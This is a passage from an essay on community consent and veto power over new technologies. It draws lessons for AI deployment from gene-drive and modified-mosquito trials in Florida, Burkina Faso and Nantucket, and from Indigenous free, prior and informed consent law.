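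On 23 April 2021, the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District and Oxitec (2021) announced release sites on Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key, with the first boxes of mosquitoes due the following week. Residents of these islands had not had their own vote, as Key Haven had. They had voted only in the 2016 county poll, which was about the older mosquito. The releases continued for three seasons, and Oxitec announced that it would make none in 2024 while it sought full commercial approval.

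Opponents at the 2020 meeting kept repeating "I do not consent". Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues (2017) argue in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* that individual consent is the wrong test for most residents near a release. They reason that living nearby does not make someone a research subject, though having blood taken or answering a survey does. They treat who can legitimately authorise a trial as a separate, open question. The same distinction applies to AI. A person whose records a hospital feeds into a model may be owed individual consent, while the neighbours of the data centre that runs it need some collective way to decide.

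### The people one frontier model affects

Suppose a Californian company trains a model on text from the public web, runs it in data centres in a few rural counties and sells access to it around the world. The table lists the main groups affected. The company can count its users and a county can count its residents. Nobody has a list of the other groups' members, so their sizes are rough estimates.

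| Group | Kind of effect | Size | Who could say yes or no for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Help with work or study; errors, dependence, loss of privacy | Many people; small for most, severe for a few | Nobody for users as a whole; a school or employer for its own use |
| Workers whose tasks the model takes over | Lower pay or loss of a job | Unknown until employers act; can cost someone a livelihood | A trade union, where there is one |
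| People whose data trained it | Unpaid use of their work; exposure of private facts | Almost anyone who has published online; slight for most, serious for some artists and writers | Professional societies for their members; nobody for the rest |
| Bystanders to misuse | Fraud, cyberattacks or, at worst, mass death | From a nuisance to a catastrophe; victims unknown in advance | Governments only |
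| Neighbours of its data centres | Higher bills, noise, pressure on water; also tax revenue | Perhaps thousands of people per site; moderate but constant | A town or county council |
| People denied its benefits | Missed treatment, teaching or income | Unknown, since few people know what they missed; can be as serious as any harm | Patients' associations for some; otherwise governments |
| Future people | A richer, poorer or more dangerous world, or none | Potentially the largest group | Nobody |

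All seven groups qualify under a broad all-affected principle. Few already have their own representative body below national government. Neighbours have a town or county council, some workers have a union, some patients have an association, and some authors have a professional society. A veto also does little for people denied the model's benefits. A patients' association can use it to block a dangerous medical system, but not to make the company release a useful one or to overrule another group's veto.

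People can belong to an affected group without knowing it. Software can sort people by their resemblance to others, for instance to charge late-night shoppers more for insurance. These customers have never met and may not know that the insurer treats them as a group. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a study of participation in American and European law, point out that people are often unaware that they belong to a vulnerable category of this kind. People who don't know they share a category could hardly organize to veto the system.

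In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues, contrary to most political theorists, that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle does not require us to include them in decisions. If he is right, a veto would not need trustees for them. But children alive today may live with a model's effects for longer than anyone who can vote on its deployment, and they would still need someone to act for them.

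### Three ways to shorten the list

One way to shorten the list is to keep only the people who face the most severe harm. Kaminski and Malgieri discuss a case about aerial surveillance of majority-Black neighbourhoods in Baltimore, in which a federal appeals court quoted the observation that mass surveillance "touches everyone, but its hand is heaviest" in disadvantaged communities. By this standard, those neighbourhoods would have a stronger claim than the rest of the city. For the Californian model, the list would still include workers who lose their livelihoods, victims of serious misuse, patients who miss treatment and perhaps future people, but not most users or most people whose data trained the model.

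Severity is a matter of degree, which votes can reflect more easily than vetoes. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that a person's vote should carry more weight the more a decision affects her. A veto can't be weighted this way, because a group can either block a deployment or not. Someone has to set a threshold of severity, and a group just below it gets no veto. Severity is also hard to apply to misuse, since nobody knows before an attack whose bank or hospital it will hit.

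Another test counts people as affected only if they cannot opt out. This excludes few groups besides users, and not even all users, since some employers require their workers to use the model. Kaminski and Malgieri doubt that people freely consent to digital services when they have no real alternative. Opting out also doesn't always work, since someone who gives her DNA to a company reveals information about her relatives too. People's inability to opt out is a good reason not to leave a risk to consumer choice, but the test is too broad to show which groups should have a veto.

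The third approach uses existing political membership. A county already has an electoral roll, a council and courts that can settle disputes about both. The approach avoids the boundary problem by adopting a boundary drawn for another purpose. That boundary may fit a data centre well, since much of the noise and pressure on water is local.

A geographical electorate is a poor fit for the model itself. It would leave out foreign users, victims of cyberattacks abroad and everyone not yet born. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues against such electorates because people's dealings with one another no longer follow territorial lines. He also observes that people who have the vote tend to resist extending it, because each new voter dilutes their power, so a geographical electorate could be hard to correct later.

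It makes sense to combine the three tests, because severity and the inability to opt out show who has a strong claim, and existing membership shows whether they have a way to use it. Neighbours of a data centre can meet all three tests if the burden on them is heavy. Workers facing redundancy meet the first two, and a union can stand in for political membership where they have one. Future victims of a cyberattack have one of the strongest claims but no organisation of their own, so a community veto would do very little for them and they would have to rely on a regulator.

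### Who speaks for a group

Existing law mostly calls for companies to consult affected people. Kaminski and Malgieri write that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides for consulting them when an organisation assesses the risks of processing their data. California's draft rules of November 2024 allow a business to involve them or their representatives but don't require it.

Kaminski and Malgieri want the law to treat affected people as rights holders, with rights that include a group right to contest AI systems. A group could challenge a system already in use, and a successful challenge could change its design or affect whether it stays in use. This group right is closer to a termination right than to a veto over release. They also cite the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, who calls for communities to have veto power over algorithms used in criminal justice.

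Any such right needs someone to exercise it. A company that invites one disabled person to a meeting has not heard from disabled people as a group, and Kaminski and Malgieri warn that the members who get invited are often the most privileged. Indigenous peoples face similar disputes over who can sign agreements on their behalf. Relying on individuals to come forward may not help. Kaminski and Malgieri cite a study by CNIL, the French data protection authority, which found that people who complained to such authorities were mostly well-educated men with good incomes.

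Advocacy organisations could act for scattered groups, such as people whose writing trained a model, but they may not answer to those groups. Fung describes work by Hans Peter Schmitz and colleagues (2011), who interviewed leaders of international charities. The leaders thought they should answer to the people they served, among others, but said that in practice they answered mainly to donors and board members. An organisation with a veto over AI models could have the same problem, and its donors might include a rival of the company whose model it was reviewing.

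Elections are a better safeguard, but they still bind the minority to the result. In Key Haven, 224 voters wanted the modified mosquito trial that the majority rejected. *Genetically Modified (GM) Mosquito Use to Reduce Mosquito-Transmitted Disease in the US*, a survey of residents there, found that gender and perceived risk strongly predicted support for modified mosquitoes. A committee made up mostly of men, or mostly of women, might therefore have decided differently from the neighbourhood as a whole.

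When a community vetoes an AI system, how much the minority who wanted it loses depends partly on whether people can refuse it individually. A school that rejects an AI tutor can still let families use it at home. But a county either has a data centre or does not, so if 65% of voters reject one, the other 35% lose whatever jobs and tax revenue it would have brought them.

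## Community agreement in gene drive field trials

Villagers cannot individually opt out of a nearby release of modified mosquitoes, just as county residents cannot individually opt out of a data centre. Gene drive researchers have dealt with this problem for more than ten years, and their trials show what happens when outsiders with a new technology ask a small community for permission.

A gene drive is a genetic element that more offspring inherit than the usual half. An ordinary gene on one of a parent's two matching chromosomes reaches about half the offspring, so a modification tends to stay rare unless it helps the animal survive or breed. A drive built with the gene-editing tool CRISPR copies itself onto the other chromosome. Nearly all the offspring then inherit it, and it can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. Scientists hope to use drives to make mosquitoes unable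 to carry the malaria parasite, or to make mosquito populations collapse. In a small laboratory study, a drive that interfered with reproduction wiped out captive mosquitoes in eight to 12 generations, according to Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?*

A gene drive could be very hard to confine. In *Mice Against Ticks*, Buchthal, Evans and colleagues (2019) cite a natural drive called the P element, which spread during the twentieth century to every wild population of one fruit fly species on six continents. They expect a self-propagating CRISPR drive to reach most connected populations of its species. According to Think Global Health, nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa by 2026. The trials there have used modified mosquitoes without a drive, partly as practice for using a drive later.

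### Permission from a community

A villager can refuse to sleep under a bed net, but she cannot stop a mosquito from flying into her house. If she could forbid the release, she would also be deciding for neighbours who wanted it. Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, reviews the guidance that the World Health Organization (WHO) issued on this problem in 2014. It asks for permission at three levels:

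- **Individuals** consent if researchers take their blood or collect data that identifies them.
- **The community** authorises the trial as a whole.
- **The government** grants a permit.

Like Kolopack and colleagues, the WHO concluded that living near a release does not make someone a research subject. When researchers collect mosquitoes inside a home, the WHO considers it more appropriate to get consent from the head of the household than from everyone who lives there. Singh traces this practice to the authority of the father in a Roman family.

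The guidance did not settle how a community should decide or who should speak for it. Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research*, reported on five weeks of online discussion of these questions among researchers, ethicists and specialists in public engagement. The participants chose the term "community agreement", meaning permission for research to proceed on negotiated conditions, with informed approval from all the relevant groups. They thought "consent" suggested individual rights, and that free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) applied mainly to Indigenous peoples and conservation.

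Researchers in this field commonly sort people into three groups, following a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine. The table shows how one project did this in Burkina Faso.

| Ring | Who belongs to it | What the project did |
|---|---|---|
| Communities | People who live close enough to a release to have a tangible and immediate interest in it | Met them as often as weekly and asked them to agree or refuse |
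| Stakeholders | People with a professional or personal interest, wherever they live, such as officials and campaigners | Met them as often as monthly, to inform and sometimes consult them |
| The public | Everyone else with hopes, fears or values at stake | Informed them through radio and newspapers |

The rings are a practical way to decide who counts as affected. Everyone gets information, but only people in the innermost ring can refuse the release. This works well when the effects stay near the village. But a self-propagating drive could move people from the outer rings into the innermost one, including people in countries that nobody had asked.

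### How Bana agreed to a release

Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium led by Imperial College London with core funding from the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, planned to work in phases, starting with sterile male mosquitoes and ending with a gene drive. Its partner in Burkina Faso, the health research institute IRSS, chose the village of Bana for the first release. Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues (2021) give the project team's own account in *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso*.

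Bana has about 130 family compounds and lies about 20 kilometres from the city of Bobo-Dioulasso. The Bobo people founded it and traditionally have no strong central ruler, so a chief's agreement alone would not have been enough. Mossi and Fulani families also live there, and the village regards them as outsiders however long ago they arrived. The researchers held 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions to find out who could legitimately speak for all these people.

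The team also had to explain the science. Together with villagers, they wrote a glossary for ideas that had no direct translation into Dioula, the local language. They showed 22 illustrated panels at meetings and put on a play after villagers asked for more variety. The team surveyed the village in 2014 and early 2019 with the same questionnaire, aiming to include every household. The first survey had 179 respondents and the second had 149.

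| What respondents knew or believed | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| There are many kinds of mosquito (true) | 69% | 93% |
| Female mosquitoes transmit malaria (true) | 94% | 97% |
| Mosquitoes form swarms (true) | 4% | 53% |
| Swarms play a part in mating (true) | 3% | 30% |
| Male mosquitoes transmit malaria (false) | 78% | 10% |
| Fatty foods transmit malaria (false) | 35% | 1% |

The change in beliefs about males mattered most, because the project planned to release modified males, which do not bite. Anyone who thought males spread malaria would have had good reason to refuse the release. Knowledge of mating improved less, even though sterile males affect a mosquito population only by mating.

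The researchers used their interviews to list possible representatives and checked the list with different groups, including women, young people and ethnic minorities. They then presented it to a meeting of the whole village for confirmation. Agreeing on how to record the decision also took long discussions, because villagers valued a person's spoken word and the researchers needed written evidence. The villagers and researchers settled on a four-page form, which the institute's ethics committee reviewed.

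Before asking for a decision, the project audited its own work in September 2017 against 49 criteria. Two of the three auditors were from Target Malaria (its global engagement manager and a member of its Mali team), and the third was an outside expert. They found that people in Bana understood the essentials but people in Souroukoudingan, a second field site, understood less. They also found gaps in the project's analysis of how power relations could affect the village's decision. The project declared itself ready only after correcting the significant failings.

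In 2018, the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed their approval on behalf of Bana. The national biosafety agency then issued its permit. In early 2019 the team ran its second survey and asked the representatives to confirm their approval verbally. On 1 July 2019 it released about 6,400 sterile male mosquitoes and 8,500 of their unmodified siblings. The trial was meant to measure how long the males lived and how far they flew, and the project told villagers that the trial would not reduce malaria.

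In the second survey, 143 of the 148 people who answered agreed with the research, and 138 thought the mosquitoes were not dangerous. But only 76 of 126 people (60%, although the paper prints 56%) could describe a release of males that would leave no offspring. The others knew that the mosquitoes were genetically modified. Many people therefore agreed to research they could not fully explain, as patients often do before an operation.

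The survey is weaker evidence of what the whole village thought. The team mainly interviewed heads of household, who in Bana are the oldest members of their families. Pare Toe and colleagues report that the views of women, young people and minorities did not differ significantly from those of other groups. But the interviewers worked for the institute that wanted to run the trial, and some villagers may have been reluctant to disappoint them.

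### The critics' case

A critic who visited the area before the release reported in Project Syndicate in December 2018 that people on the outskirts of the villages knew much less about the project than those at the centre, and that Target Malaria was their only source of information. Leaders in nearby Nasso had met the project's staff but still had questions about possible harm. Several interviewees wanted the release halted until someone had investigated the risks properly.

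The critic does not report how many people were interviewed or how they were chosen, and two activists came along on one of the trips. Finding a few uninformed people on the edge of a village is consistent with the survey, in which two in five respondents could not describe the release. The critic also argues that the project needed consent from a much wider area because wind can carry mosquitoes hundreds of miles. That is a serious objection to a gene drive but a weak one to the 2019 trial, because sterile males leave no descendants to spread.

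The complaint about one-sided information is harder to dismiss. The project explained the risks, tested whether people had understood, and judged whether they had understood well enough. Pare Toe and colleagues reply that critics overlook the ethics committee and the regulators, who were separate from the project. But they concede that neither the ethics review nor the regulators' public consultation includes a public report before a study starts. A villager who distrusted the project therefore could not have checked its account against the committee's or the regulators' findings before the study started.

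Payment could also have affected what villagers heard about the project. The project trained 43 young people from Bana to help collect mosquitoes, and its auditors found that casual workers and study participants played a critical part in teaching the rest of the village. People who earn money from a project have a reason to speak well of it. Field research needs local workers, and paying them does not show that the project bought the village's agreement. But Pare Toe and colleagues do not report how much they were paid, so readers cannot judge how large the incentive was.

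An introduction to a press release by the Coalition for Monitoring Biotechnology Activities (2025), an alliance of groups in Burkina Faso, accuses the project of using intimidation, fear and false promises to divide communities. It offers no evidence, and the charges conflict with the auditors' interviews with women, young people and minorities. An independent investigation could have tested both accounts.

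Think Global Health proposes that developers supply the mosquitoes and the safety data but leave trials to independent African-led groups. Developers would then no longer be the main ones explaining the risks to the public or judging whether the technology was ready. A county deciding on a hospital's AI system would need similar independence from the vendor.

### The halt at Souroukoudingan

By 2025 Target Malaria was ready for its next phase, releasing a strain of mosquito whose offspring are almost all male. This strain also had no gene drive. The national biosafety agency authorised a release on 11 July, and the environmental assessment agency gave a favourable opinion four days later. An ethics committee approved it too, and the villages at the field sites agreed, according to Target Malaria. On 11 August researchers released about 16,000 modified males at Souroukoudingan.

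A week later, police raided the research institute in Bobo-Dioulasso. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, cites minutes of a meeting at which scientists complained that officers had sealed their laboratories as crime scenes and searched everyone in case they had mosquitoes in their pockets. The same day, the authorities ordered the team to suspend its work. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had terminated all of Target Malaria's activities in the country. The scientists killed the mosquitoes in their laboratory, and the government sent a team to spray insecticide in Souroukoudingan.

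Neither the village's agreement nor the permits legally bound the ministry. The biosafety agency that authorised the release worked under the technical supervision of the ministry that ended the project six weeks later. Target Malaria does not mention anyone consulting the village about the halt.

In Burkina Faso, the village of Souroukoudingan, the ethics committee, the two agencies and the ministry were all supposed to be able to stop the release, and the ministry did. The village had agreed to the release but had no way to protect that decision. This does not mean that a village veto had failed, because a veto cannot make a project go ahead. Similarly, a county that had approved an AI system for its hospital would lose the system if the national government banned it.

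These trials also do not show that a village's refusal would have been binding. Target Malaria had committed not to proceed without the informed agreement of the people directly affected, and the ethics committee had reviewed the process for obtaining it. This protected the villages more than a private promise would have. But both villages agreed, so nobody found out what would have happened if one had refused after years of work and spending.

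The government also had a claim to a say, because the programme was meant to lead to a gene drive that could spread across the country and over its borders. The males released in August would have affected little beyond the village, so Souroukoudingan could reasonably decide on the trial, but not on the whole programme. The Coalition for Monitoring Biotechnology Activities welcomed the halt as a defence of the country's scientific and health sovereignty. Target Malaria regretted the interruption of years of work but accepted the decision, saying it respected the sovereignty of governments.

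The project showed no sign of restarting in Burkina Faso in 2026. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) puts the country's reported malaria cases in 2025 at about 7.3 million, down 32% in a year, and reported deaths at just under 2,000, down 44%. Neither one small release in August nor the spraying of one village can explain a national decline. Opponents of gene drives can cite the figures as evidence that existing methods still work. Supporters can reply that millions of people still catch malaria every year and that many deaths go unreported. The WHO estimated more than 16,000 malaria deaths in the country in 2023.

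In Uganda, Target Malaria was still working with regulators and communities in 2026, using strains without a gene drive, and had no release planned, according to Think Global Health. Mali has left the consortium. *Neocolonial Experiment*, a Gen-ethisches Netzwerk article critical of the project, describes the reasons as unclear.

### Asking before the experiments begin

In Bana, villagers could accept or refuse a mosquito that scientists had already designed. A project on the Massachusetts islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard asked residents much earlier in the process. The islands have some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the United States. People catch the disease from ticks, and many ticks pick it up by feeding on white-footed mice. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed releasing mice that would be born immune and pass their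 immunity to their offspring, so that fewer ticks would carry the disease.

In June 2016 Esvelt and two colleagues presented several versions of this idea to about 30 people at a meeting of Nantucket's Board of Health. The next month they gave the same talk to health officials from Martha's Vineyard and to about 100 residents and visitors in a library there. They had not yet begun any experiments for the project. Buchthal and colleagues describe three choices that they put to these audiences:

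- **Immunity:** the mice could resist Lyme disease, the ticks themselves, or both.
- **Source of the DNA:** the scientists could use only DNA from white-footed mice, or add genes from other species, which would be quicker and might work better.
- **Method of release:** they could release a large number of immune mice, or a much smaller number carrying a local gene drive.

On a show of hands, people strongly favoured making the mice resistant to both Lyme disease and ticks. In conversations afterwards, a smaller majority seemed to prefer using only the mice's own DNA. This preference led the researchers to drop the CRISPR drive, which needs genes that mice do not have. They planned instead to release enough immune mice to outnumber the wild ones in spring, when the population is low. In their example, a field with 100 wild mice would receive 300 immune ones. They expected predators, disease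 and food shortages to keep the total within its normal autumn peak of 500 to 800.

The researchers told residents that they would not build a self-propagating drive under any circumstances, because it would probably escape to the mainland and reach every other population of white-footed mice. Even a unanimous vote on Nantucket could not have given permission for people in mainland states such as Ohio.

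The meetings were only modestly democratic. Attendees were self-selected, some were visitors, and nobody counted votes on the source of the DNA. The presenters also tried to change people's minds, often by asking who had recently eaten beef and then explaining that a quarter of the cow genome originally came from snakes. Buchthal and colleagues acknowledge that the presenters framed the DNA options without help from the team's two specialists in science and society, and promise to involve them in future. Even so, residents had more influence over the design than the people of Bana did, because the scientists had not yet spent years on a particular version.

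The residents are also supposed to have the final say. WBUR (2017) reported that they could stop the whole project. Malcolm MacNab, who chaired the island's Board of Health, expected the question to go to Town Meeting, where Nantucket's voters decide local matters. He thought it would be unfair for the board to decide alone, according to MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme*. Graziadei's *Plan For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket* reports that several years later he said only that the project would probably need some kind of community vote. The islanders' power appears to rest on the researchers' promise and local custom rather than on a statute. If the researchers keep their promise, the islanders will have more power than the advisory ballot gave voters in the Florida Keys.

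A Town Meeting vote would leave out some affected people. Summer visitors and seasonal residents, who temporarily raise the islands' population about tenfold, are also at risk of Lyme disease, but only permanent residents can vote. Martha's Vineyard is also divided into six towns. If five voted for the immune mice and one voted against, the mice could still cross into the town that rejected them.

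The project has moved slowly. In October 2024 the team told Nantucket's Select Board that it had bred the first laboratory mice with inherited resistance to Lyme disease, but it still had to do the same in white-footed mice. Esvelt said the mice would carry only antibodies from their own species because many islanders had objected to anything else (Graziadei, *Proposal For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket*). The next step, a trial on a small private island, would need approval from federal regulators. By 2025 the researchers had returned to Nantucket for more than ten public meetings (MIT Media Lab). In June 2026 FOX 5 Atlanta's *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution* still described the idea as one that researchers were exploring, and reported no release or vote.

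Some of this delay comes from the science, since nobody had made heritable edits to the genes of white-footed mice before. But the islands also show how hard it can be to get a community to agree to anything, even while its members continue to catch Lyme disease. Sam Telford, a tick researcher on the team, had worked with Nantucket on tick-borne disease for 30 years without persuading it to commit to any measure. Culling deer reduces the number of ticks, but hunters want deer to hunt and other people are fond of them.

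### Drives that stay within a border

Esvelt's team would rather limit an intervention's effects to an existing community than enlarge the group that decides, which is the usual response when effects cross a boundary. An island helps because few mice arrive or leave. On the mainland, the same result would require a local gene drive, which is designed to stop spreading.

One proposed design, the daisy drive, splits a gene drive into a chain of parts. Suppose part A gives a mouse immunity. Part B makes A spread, and part C makes B spread, but nothing makes C spread. As the released mice breed with wild ones, C becomes rarer in each generation. Once C is gone, B becomes rarer too, and eventually A stops spreading. Scientists could make the drive last longer by adding parts to the chain or releasing more mice.

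Another design adds a threshold, so the modification spreads only where modified animals already make up a large enough share of the population. If a few modified mice stray into the next town, they mostly breed with wild mice there, and the modification dies out. Buchthal and colleagues hope a town could use this design to keep the engineered genes within its borders.

| Method | How far the modification should spread | Who could plausibly agree to it |
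|---|---|---|
| Sterile males | No further than the released insects fly | A village |
| Many immune mice on an island, with no drive | Across the island, fading over decades | The island's voters |
| Daisy drive | Around the release site, for a limited number of generations | A district or region |
| Threshold drive | Only where modified animals are common | A town |
| Self-propagating drive | Potentially wherever the species lives | All the countries concerned |

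Local drives were still at an early stage when Buchthal and colleagues wrote. The team told islanders that a daisy drive for mice was theoretical and might prove impossible, and its laboratory research on threshold drives used other rodents. Models may also mispredict the spread, or someone may carry modified animals to a new place. Confining the genes does not confine every effect, since a hawk that eats immune mice in one town may nest in another.

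AI companies can sometimes limit a deployment to a community in a similar way. A company that hosts a medical model can offer it only to hospitals in counties that have agreed to it, though it could not do this if it had published the weights. Each county's veto would then cover roughly the patients whom the model's errors could hurt. Limiting a deployment this way does little to protect the victims of cyberattacks, who may live anywhere.

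### What the 2021 workshop left open

The participants in the 2021 workshop came from the professional networks of Target Malaria and two African partners, so most had some sympathy for the research. They nevertheless acknowledged that they could not agree on a general definition of a community. Nobody yet knew how far or how quickly gene-drive mosquitoes would travel, and a drive might connect people who shared no culture, interests or form of government.

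One proposal was to treat villages differently according to their place in a trial. Villages at a release site would negotiate directly with researchers. Villages in the surrounding area, where researchers would only monitor the mosquitoes, might deal with researchers through local authorities. This would save much time but give less control to people in the surrounding villages, whom the drive would reach a little later.

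Thizy and colleagues report that an outside monitor could reduce conflicts of interest, but might also make villagers feel that their own judgement did not count. Few organisations besides the project would be likely to fund an evaluation, and an evaluator funded by the project may not seem independent. The participants also left open who should set the standards for judging whether an agreement was good enough.

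They did agree that a community should be able to change its mind. Research takes years, so communities would have repeated chances to renegotiate or end an agreement. This right is effective for sterile males, since the researchers can stop releasing them and the last ones soon die. With a self-propagating drive, the mosquitoes would keep spreading it after the researchers stopped work. A community would therefore have to use its power before the first release, when it knew least about the effects.

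The workshop's least developed answer concerned neighbouring communities that disagree. Suppose one village wants a gene drive because malaria is killing its children, while the next village fears how it might affect the local environment. Whether or not the release goes ahead, one village will have decided for the other. Thizy and colleagues write that the communities would need a legitimate way to deliberate, but leave its design to further work. The participants did not think this urgent, because they expected no gene drive trial on that scale in the medium term. An AI company that makes a new model available worldwide would face the same kind of disagreement from the first day.

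## Free, prior and informed consent, and whether it is a veto

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the standard under which Indigenous peoples decide collectively, in advance and without pressure, on projects that affect them. The gene drive workshop chose the term "community agreement" instead. FPIC has a much longer legal history than community agreement, but governments, courts and Indigenous organisations still disagree about whether a refusal is binding.

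### What the four words require

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a panel that advises the Human Rights Council, explained the terms in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018).

Consent is free if nobody has coerced, harassed or manipulated the people giving it, and if they choose their own representatives and help decide how the consultation will run. It is prior if it comes before any decision that lets the project go ahead. Consultation should begin while the developer is still designing the project, and the people need enough time to reach a decision in their own way. Consent is informed if they receive accurate information about the project in a language they understand, including its size, its pace, its possible harms and whether it can be reversed. An AI company that planned to publish a model's weights would have to explain that it could never recall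 them.

Consent means explicit agreement by the people as a whole. No individual member can give or withhold it, because the right protects the group. The study, a UN Human Rights Council document, requires agreement to each phase of a project, with regular chances to review it. By that standard, a people's acceptance of a company's first model would not cover its successor.

### Clauses that forbid and clauses that require asking

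The standard comes mainly from two international texts. One is the *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (1989), usually called Convention 169, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. It is a treaty, but it binds only the 24 states that have ratified it, according to Native News Online. The other is the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations (2007) adopted as a General Assembly resolution. It applies more widely but does not bind states as a treaty would.

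| Clause | Subject | What the state must do | If the people refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 169, Article 6(2) | Laws and administrative measures | Consult with the aim of reaching agreement or consent | The state may proceed |
| Convention 169, Article 15(2) | Minerals that the state owns | Consult to find out whether the project would harm the people's interests | The state may proceed, but the people should receive compensation for damage |
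| Convention 169, Article 16(2) | Relocation | Obtain consent | The state may proceed after a legal procedure, such as a public inquiry |
| Declaration, Article 10 | Relocation | Obtain consent and agree on compensation | The state may not proceed |
| Declaration, Article 29(2) | Hazardous materials on the people's land | Ensure that nobody stores or dumps them without consent | The state may not proceed |
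| Declaration, Article 19 | Laws and administrative measures | Consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent | Disputed |
| Declaration, Article 32(2) | Projects affecting land or resources | Consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent | Disputed |

Most mines, dams and data centres would come under Article 32(2), so much depends on how the phrase "in order to obtain" is read. On one reading, it describes the purpose of the consultation, and a state that consults honestly but fails to get consent has done its duty. On the other, the later words "prior to the approval" mean that the state must obtain consent before it approves the project.

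The wording favours the first reading. Articles 10 and 29 contain explicit prohibitions, so the drafters could have written one for project approvals too. A 1994 draft of the Declaration would have let Indigenous peoples require states to obtain their consent before approving a project, but governments negotiated a weaker text. However, the Declaration also gives these peoples a right to self-determination (Article 3) and a right to control their lands (Article 26). Those rights would mean little if a state could hear a refusal and approve the project anyway.

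### The dispute over the word "veto"

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, partly because they feared that it would give one group a veto over national decisions. All four later endorsed it, but the fear remained. When Canada was passing a law to implement the Declaration in 2021, its justice minister told senators that free, prior and informed consent was not a veto over government decisions, according to DRIPA Facts, a website about British Columbia's equivalent law.

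In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on logging and mining that Suriname had allowed in Saramaka territory without the people's agreement. The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped from slavery and settled in the forest. The court held that for large projects with a significant impact on such a territory, the state must both consult the people and obtain their consent. It based this on their rights to property, cultural integrity and survival.

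*Saramaka* thus makes the power to refuse depend on the scale of the harm. In 2018, the Expert Mechanism similarly described a sliding scale on which consent is required when the impact is significant and direct. Colombia's Constitutional Court requires consent in three situations: displacement, the storage of toxic waste, and a threat to the group's existence.

In June 2026 guidance, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2026) rejected any such threshold. It argued that rulings like *Saramaka* set minimum standards for particular cases, and that states need consent whenever a decision could harm an Indigenous people's rights. That is a generous reading of a judgment about large projects, and no court has to follow it. The Working Group also denied that FPIC gives anyone an unconditional right to block a project permanently. A refusal applies to one proposal at one time, and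 the developer may return with a better one, though the people's wishes should govern whether and when it does.

The Expert Mechanism objects to the word "veto" because it thinks arguing over the word undermines the legitimacy of FPIC, which it sees as a negotiation between a people and a state. It still treats refusal as more than advice. A state that goes ahead despite a refusal enters "a legal grey area", has to prove that its decision is necessary and proportionate, and cannot rely on commercial profit as its reason.

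Negotiating without the power to refuse can also work against the people who take part. In a case about Sámi reindeer herding, Norway's Supreme Court cited the Sámi Parliament's participation to support a decision the parliament had not consented to. The Expert Mechanism warned that rulings like this could discourage Indigenous peoples from participating at all.

Recent Canadian cases show that a court can do a lot for a people while denying them a veto. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission had approved a low-level nuclear waste site that would replace 37 hectares of old forest. Kebaowek First Nation objected, and the commission argued that it had no authority to decide how to apply the Declaration. In February 2025 the Federal Court disagreed and quashed the approval. According to The Equity, a Quebec newspaper, Justice Julie Blackhawk ordered the commission's staff and the developer to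 consult Kebaowek again under the FPIC standard and finish by 30 September 2026.

But the court also held that FPIC is a "right to a robust process" rather than a veto, according to the law firm Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025). The case involved hazardous waste, the subject of Article 29(2), which is one of the Declaration's two clearest prohibitions. If a court applying that article orders only more consultation, a people relying on Article 32(2) can hardly expect a stronger remedy. The ruling may not be final, since the campaign group RAVEN reports an appeal in *Kebaowek's Win at the Federal Court Is Being Appealed*.

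The same project also had a legal setback under an ordinary environmental law. In 2026, in a separate case about species at risk, the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the developer's appeal and sent the matter back to the responsible minister because the reasons given for the decision were inadequate. The ruling did not depend on anyone's consent. Persaud, in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*, welcomes it as a gain for the environment.

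A British Columbia decision strengthened the Declaration but did not settle what happens after a community refuses consent. In *Gitxaala v. British Columbia*, decided on 5 December 2025, the province's Court of Appeal considered a system that let prospectors register mineral claims on Indigenous territories. A majority found the system inconsistent with Article 32(2) and held that the Declaration had "immediate legal effect" in the province, according to OKT Law (2025). Stano, in a commentary for another law firm, leaves it to future cases to show how FPIC will work in practice. Stano also cites a same-day news report in which the premier said the province might revise its law on the Declaration. A legislature that grants such a right by ordinary statute can weaken it after a court enforces it.

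Canadian law gives Indigenous peoples more power where they have proved that they own the land. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court held that others need the owners' consent to use it. The government can override a refusal only if it has consulted properly, has a compelling purpose, acts proportionately and does not substantially deprive future generations of the land's benefits. This is a binding veto with a stated override, though a government lawyer might not call it a veto. When Canadian ministers and judges deny that a veto exists, they usually mean an absolute one, which few advocates of community power over AI are asking for.

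### A statute that grants a veto

Australia's Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976 sets out more definitely what happens after a refusal. Part IV covers mining on land that Aboriginal people own under the Act, about half of the Territory.

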